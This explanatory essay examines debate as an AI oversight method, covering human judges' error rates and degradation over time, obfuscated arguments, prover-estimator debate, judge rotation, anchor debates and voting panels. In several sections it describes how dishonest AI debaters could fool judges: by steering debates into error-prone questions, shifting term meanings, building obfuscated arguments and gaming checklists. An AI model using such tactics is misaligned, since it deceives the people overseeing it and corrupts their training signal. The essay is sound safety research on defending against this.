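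The proposed rule tests whether an argument can withstand the worst-case errors in the human judge's answers. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. If ε is 2%, Bob may flag any set of questions that makes up at most 2% of the total. When the judge is asked a flagged question, Bob can change the answer to anything he likes. If Alice's case rests on one human answer, Bob can flag that question and win. Alice wins if her case rests on many answers and still holds after Bob reverses all the ones he is allowed to flag. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument survives every possible set of errors of that size.

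The rule may be too generous to Bob. A reader of the post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions. If Bob can choose what to flag after seeing the topic, he may be able to flag everything that matters, and Alice will lose even when she is right.

A judge's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 2% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters will not bring them ordinary questions. If debaters learn to steer half of their debates into that 2%, the judge will be wrong about half the time. Reading the debates shows developers which questions come up, but not which answers are wrong.

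In the discussion of the UK AISI post, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers and received two suggestions. Developers could pay for better answers to a sample of questions, such as from expert teams with more time. Or they could raise ε until the rule starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. The second option sets the tolerance by its effect on useful work, so it may be less strict than safety requires.

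None of this theory includes a judge who changes over time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgment as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question. Hilton and Irving let the answers vary at random, but the pattern of error stays the same. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI alignment in general treats people as a fixed target, even though interacting with AI may change their values. If people's error rate rises from 2% when developers measure it to 5% a year later, a proof that assumes 2% no longer applies.

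Judge degradation would weaken two of the four claims in Buhl and colleagues' safety case for an AI research agent in a sealed data centre. The four claims are that training has brought the debaters close to their best play, that such play is mostly honest, that the agent's error rate stays low while it is in use, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. The claim that good play is honest depends directly on the judges. The claim that the error rate stays low also depends on them, because the safety case relies on continued debate training to correct any drift in the agent. If the judges have degraded too, that training could make the agent worse.

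Repeated checks might not catch the problem. The plan puts the agent's final research paper through several debates and accepts it only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate by luck, it would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. But if it passed because of a mistake the judges always make, it would pass all five every time.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they do not think anyone can make a strong version of the whole argument yet. They mention "degradation of human performance due to overreliance", but as a risk from a second AI system that advises the researchers, and they leave that risk to a separate argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this type for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life. For debate,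 addressing those risks would have to include retesting the judges for as long as training continues.

### Debates that end in one small question

Debate theory usually assumes that the judge settles only part of the question. In recursive debate, the debaters split a question into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can settle.

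*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other looks for faults. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic objects to one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

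This could protect a judge from much of the rhetoric, because a question about a version number leaves little room for style. But a judge who sees only the last question can miss a trick that runs through the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could change the sense of a term from one place to another, so that every small claim is acceptable but the conclusion is false. The debaters also steer the argument, so a dishonest one could end it on a question that people tend to get wrong.

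Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They also argue that judges must handle the worst claims debaters can steer them towards, not just typical ones. If a judge's ability to assess arguments degraded, debaters would have more such claims to use.

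Even small random errors can matter when a debate has many levels. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 meet that condition. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. If Alice says exactly 50 papers meet the condition, one error is enough to remove the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

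With three levels of splitting and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob catches a lie in about one debate in 64, so the debaters have to repeat the debate many times. Suppose Alice is honest and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims at random. Over 64 repetitions, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 47%, or 73% if the judge's error rate is 2%. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that the judge's answers are correct. In practice, developers would need several people to check each rejection, which would help only if those people didn't share the same error.

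### How a steady judge can still fail

A judge whose judgment never degraded and who never made a mistake could still reward a false answer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they found while testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

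Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. The honest debater proves that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, but they built obfuscated arguments that were harder to recognise for all the physics questions they studied.

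The debater keeps adding claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten such claims, all independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. Neither the debater nor the opponent knows which claims are false.

The judge cannot solve this by being careful. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being sound. If each step has a 96% chance, the whole argument has only a 29% chance. A judge who looks at one step has to distinguish 96% from 99% to tell these arguments apart. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

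Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to make obfuscation a losing strategy. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of the smaller claims and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the prime factors example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she cannot reliably say which estimate is wrong or in which direction. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

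The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A correct proof that depends on every one of a hundred uncertain steps would not be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge cannot distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated one. They revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the original definition of stability. The corrected result guarantees honesty on average over many questions, and the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* extends this guarantee to each individual question.

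Real AI systems might not learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts and used larger AI models to check the final claims. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. But their debaters had only one billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

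### Fewer human decisions

Until an experiment measures degradation in human judges, nobody can show that a safeguard prevents it. For now, the evidence for safeguards comes from theory and from experiments on other kinds of error. In the closest experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, an extra reply from the solver partly made up for an AI judge's weakness. But that judge lacked reasoning ability, and a person who had come to prefer fluent arguments might find the extra reply persuasive just because it was fluent. Limiting the length of arguments might also help, as might telling judges the correct answer after each verdict when it is known.

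If exposure does the damage, developers could ask less of each judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a long calculation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step alone. If the calculation has s steps, the judge has to read at most this many bits (single yes-or-no symbols):

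log₂(s) + 3

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Twenty identify which step to check, and the other three give that step's result and its two inputs, so the judge has to check only one step.

This greatly reduces the judge's work within one debate, but training needs many debates, and a judge who decides a thousand of them still makes a thousand checks. Each verdict depends entirely on a single check, and the proof assumes that the judge never gets it wrong and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It is still unknown whether debates between real language models need as few checks, or how much judging is needed for questions that depend on human values.

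### New judges and known answers

Rotating judges would limit how many adversarial arguments any one person reads. If nobody judged more than 150 debates, a million debates would need about 6,700 people. New judges would have no damage from earlier debates, but they would also lack any resistance their predecessors had built up. They would still have ordinary human weaknesses, such as the susceptibility to rhetoric that people showed in a single debate in the detective experiment. Rotation might therefore prevent degradation but do little about judge hacking, since debaters could keep using whatever works on newcomers.

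Anchor debates could reveal a decline in judges' accuracy, though they would not prevent it. To detect a fall from a known accuracy of 80% to 70% in one person, with the same error limits as in the proposed experiment, developers would need about 140 anchor verdicts. If one debate in twenty were an anchor, that person would have to judge about 2,800 debates. Pooling judges would be much faster, because sixty judges who had each judged three anchors in their latest 60 debates would supply 180 verdicts. That would be enough to detect the same fall in the group's average, but not to identify who had declined. After detecting a fall, developers could discard the verdicts given since the last good result.

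If developers draw anchors from ordinary questions, they may miss the errors that debaters have learned to steer towards. It would be better to use the questions on which recent debates ended, with answers from experts who had much more time than the judges. The discussion of the UK AISI post suggests the same method for estimating human error.

Checklists could keep judges careful as the work becomes routine. In every debate, a judge might have to confirm that each quotation supports its claim and that each side has answered the other's main objection. The detective experiment gives some reason for caution, because attention to physical evidence was associated with better verdicts in only one story. Debaters could also learn to satisfy the checklist without improving their reasons. Buhl and colleagues suggest placing some restrictions on the debate rather than on the judge, by letting debaters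 block types of claim that people tend to judge wrongly. Developers would need to know which types those are.

### Panels

Several judges can be more accurate than one if they make different mistakes. When three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers cases where all three are right and the second covers cases where exactly two are. Panels of eleven work in the same way:

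| Accuracy of each judge | How errors fall | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independently | 78% | 92% |
| 45% | Independently | 43% | 37% |
| 70% | All judges wrong in the same debates | 70% | 70% |

Majority voting therefore magnifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If the accuracy of three independent judges each fell by 25 percentage points, from 70% to 45%, the accuracy of their majority vote would fall by 35 points, from 78% to 43%. If the judges all make the same errors, voting gives no benefit. Judges who have read the same debaters for months may well come to share errors, even if they started with different ones.

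*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels on its debates about science and technology by combining verdicts that people had given individually. When confident verdicts got more weight, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal weights, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Most of that rise came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added about four percentage points. The published percentages imply that 47 of 72 group decisions were correct. An accuracy of 61.3% would have given about 44, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

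Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one correct answer among 127 people. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this change could be due to chance.

The study's results with AI panels suggest why discussion can fail. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but it did not improve panels of seven copies of the same model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the results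 don't show which kind of variety helped. For human panels, the results favour choosing people with different backgrounds and collecting their votes before they talk, but nobody has tested whether this keeps a panel reliable over months of judging.

Unanimity within a panel of judges can be a warning sign. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts and committees that an outside power has captured. When that power forces every member to agree, unanimity becomes a sign of capture, and the best defence is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. Debaters who had found a weakness common to all the judges could produce the same pattern. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time should agree unanimously in about 37% of debates. Developers can count unanimous verdicts without knowing any true answers, and a steady rise would be a reason to investigate. The rise could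 also mean that honest debaters were making clearer arguments, in which case accuracy on new anchor debates from the same debaters should rise too.
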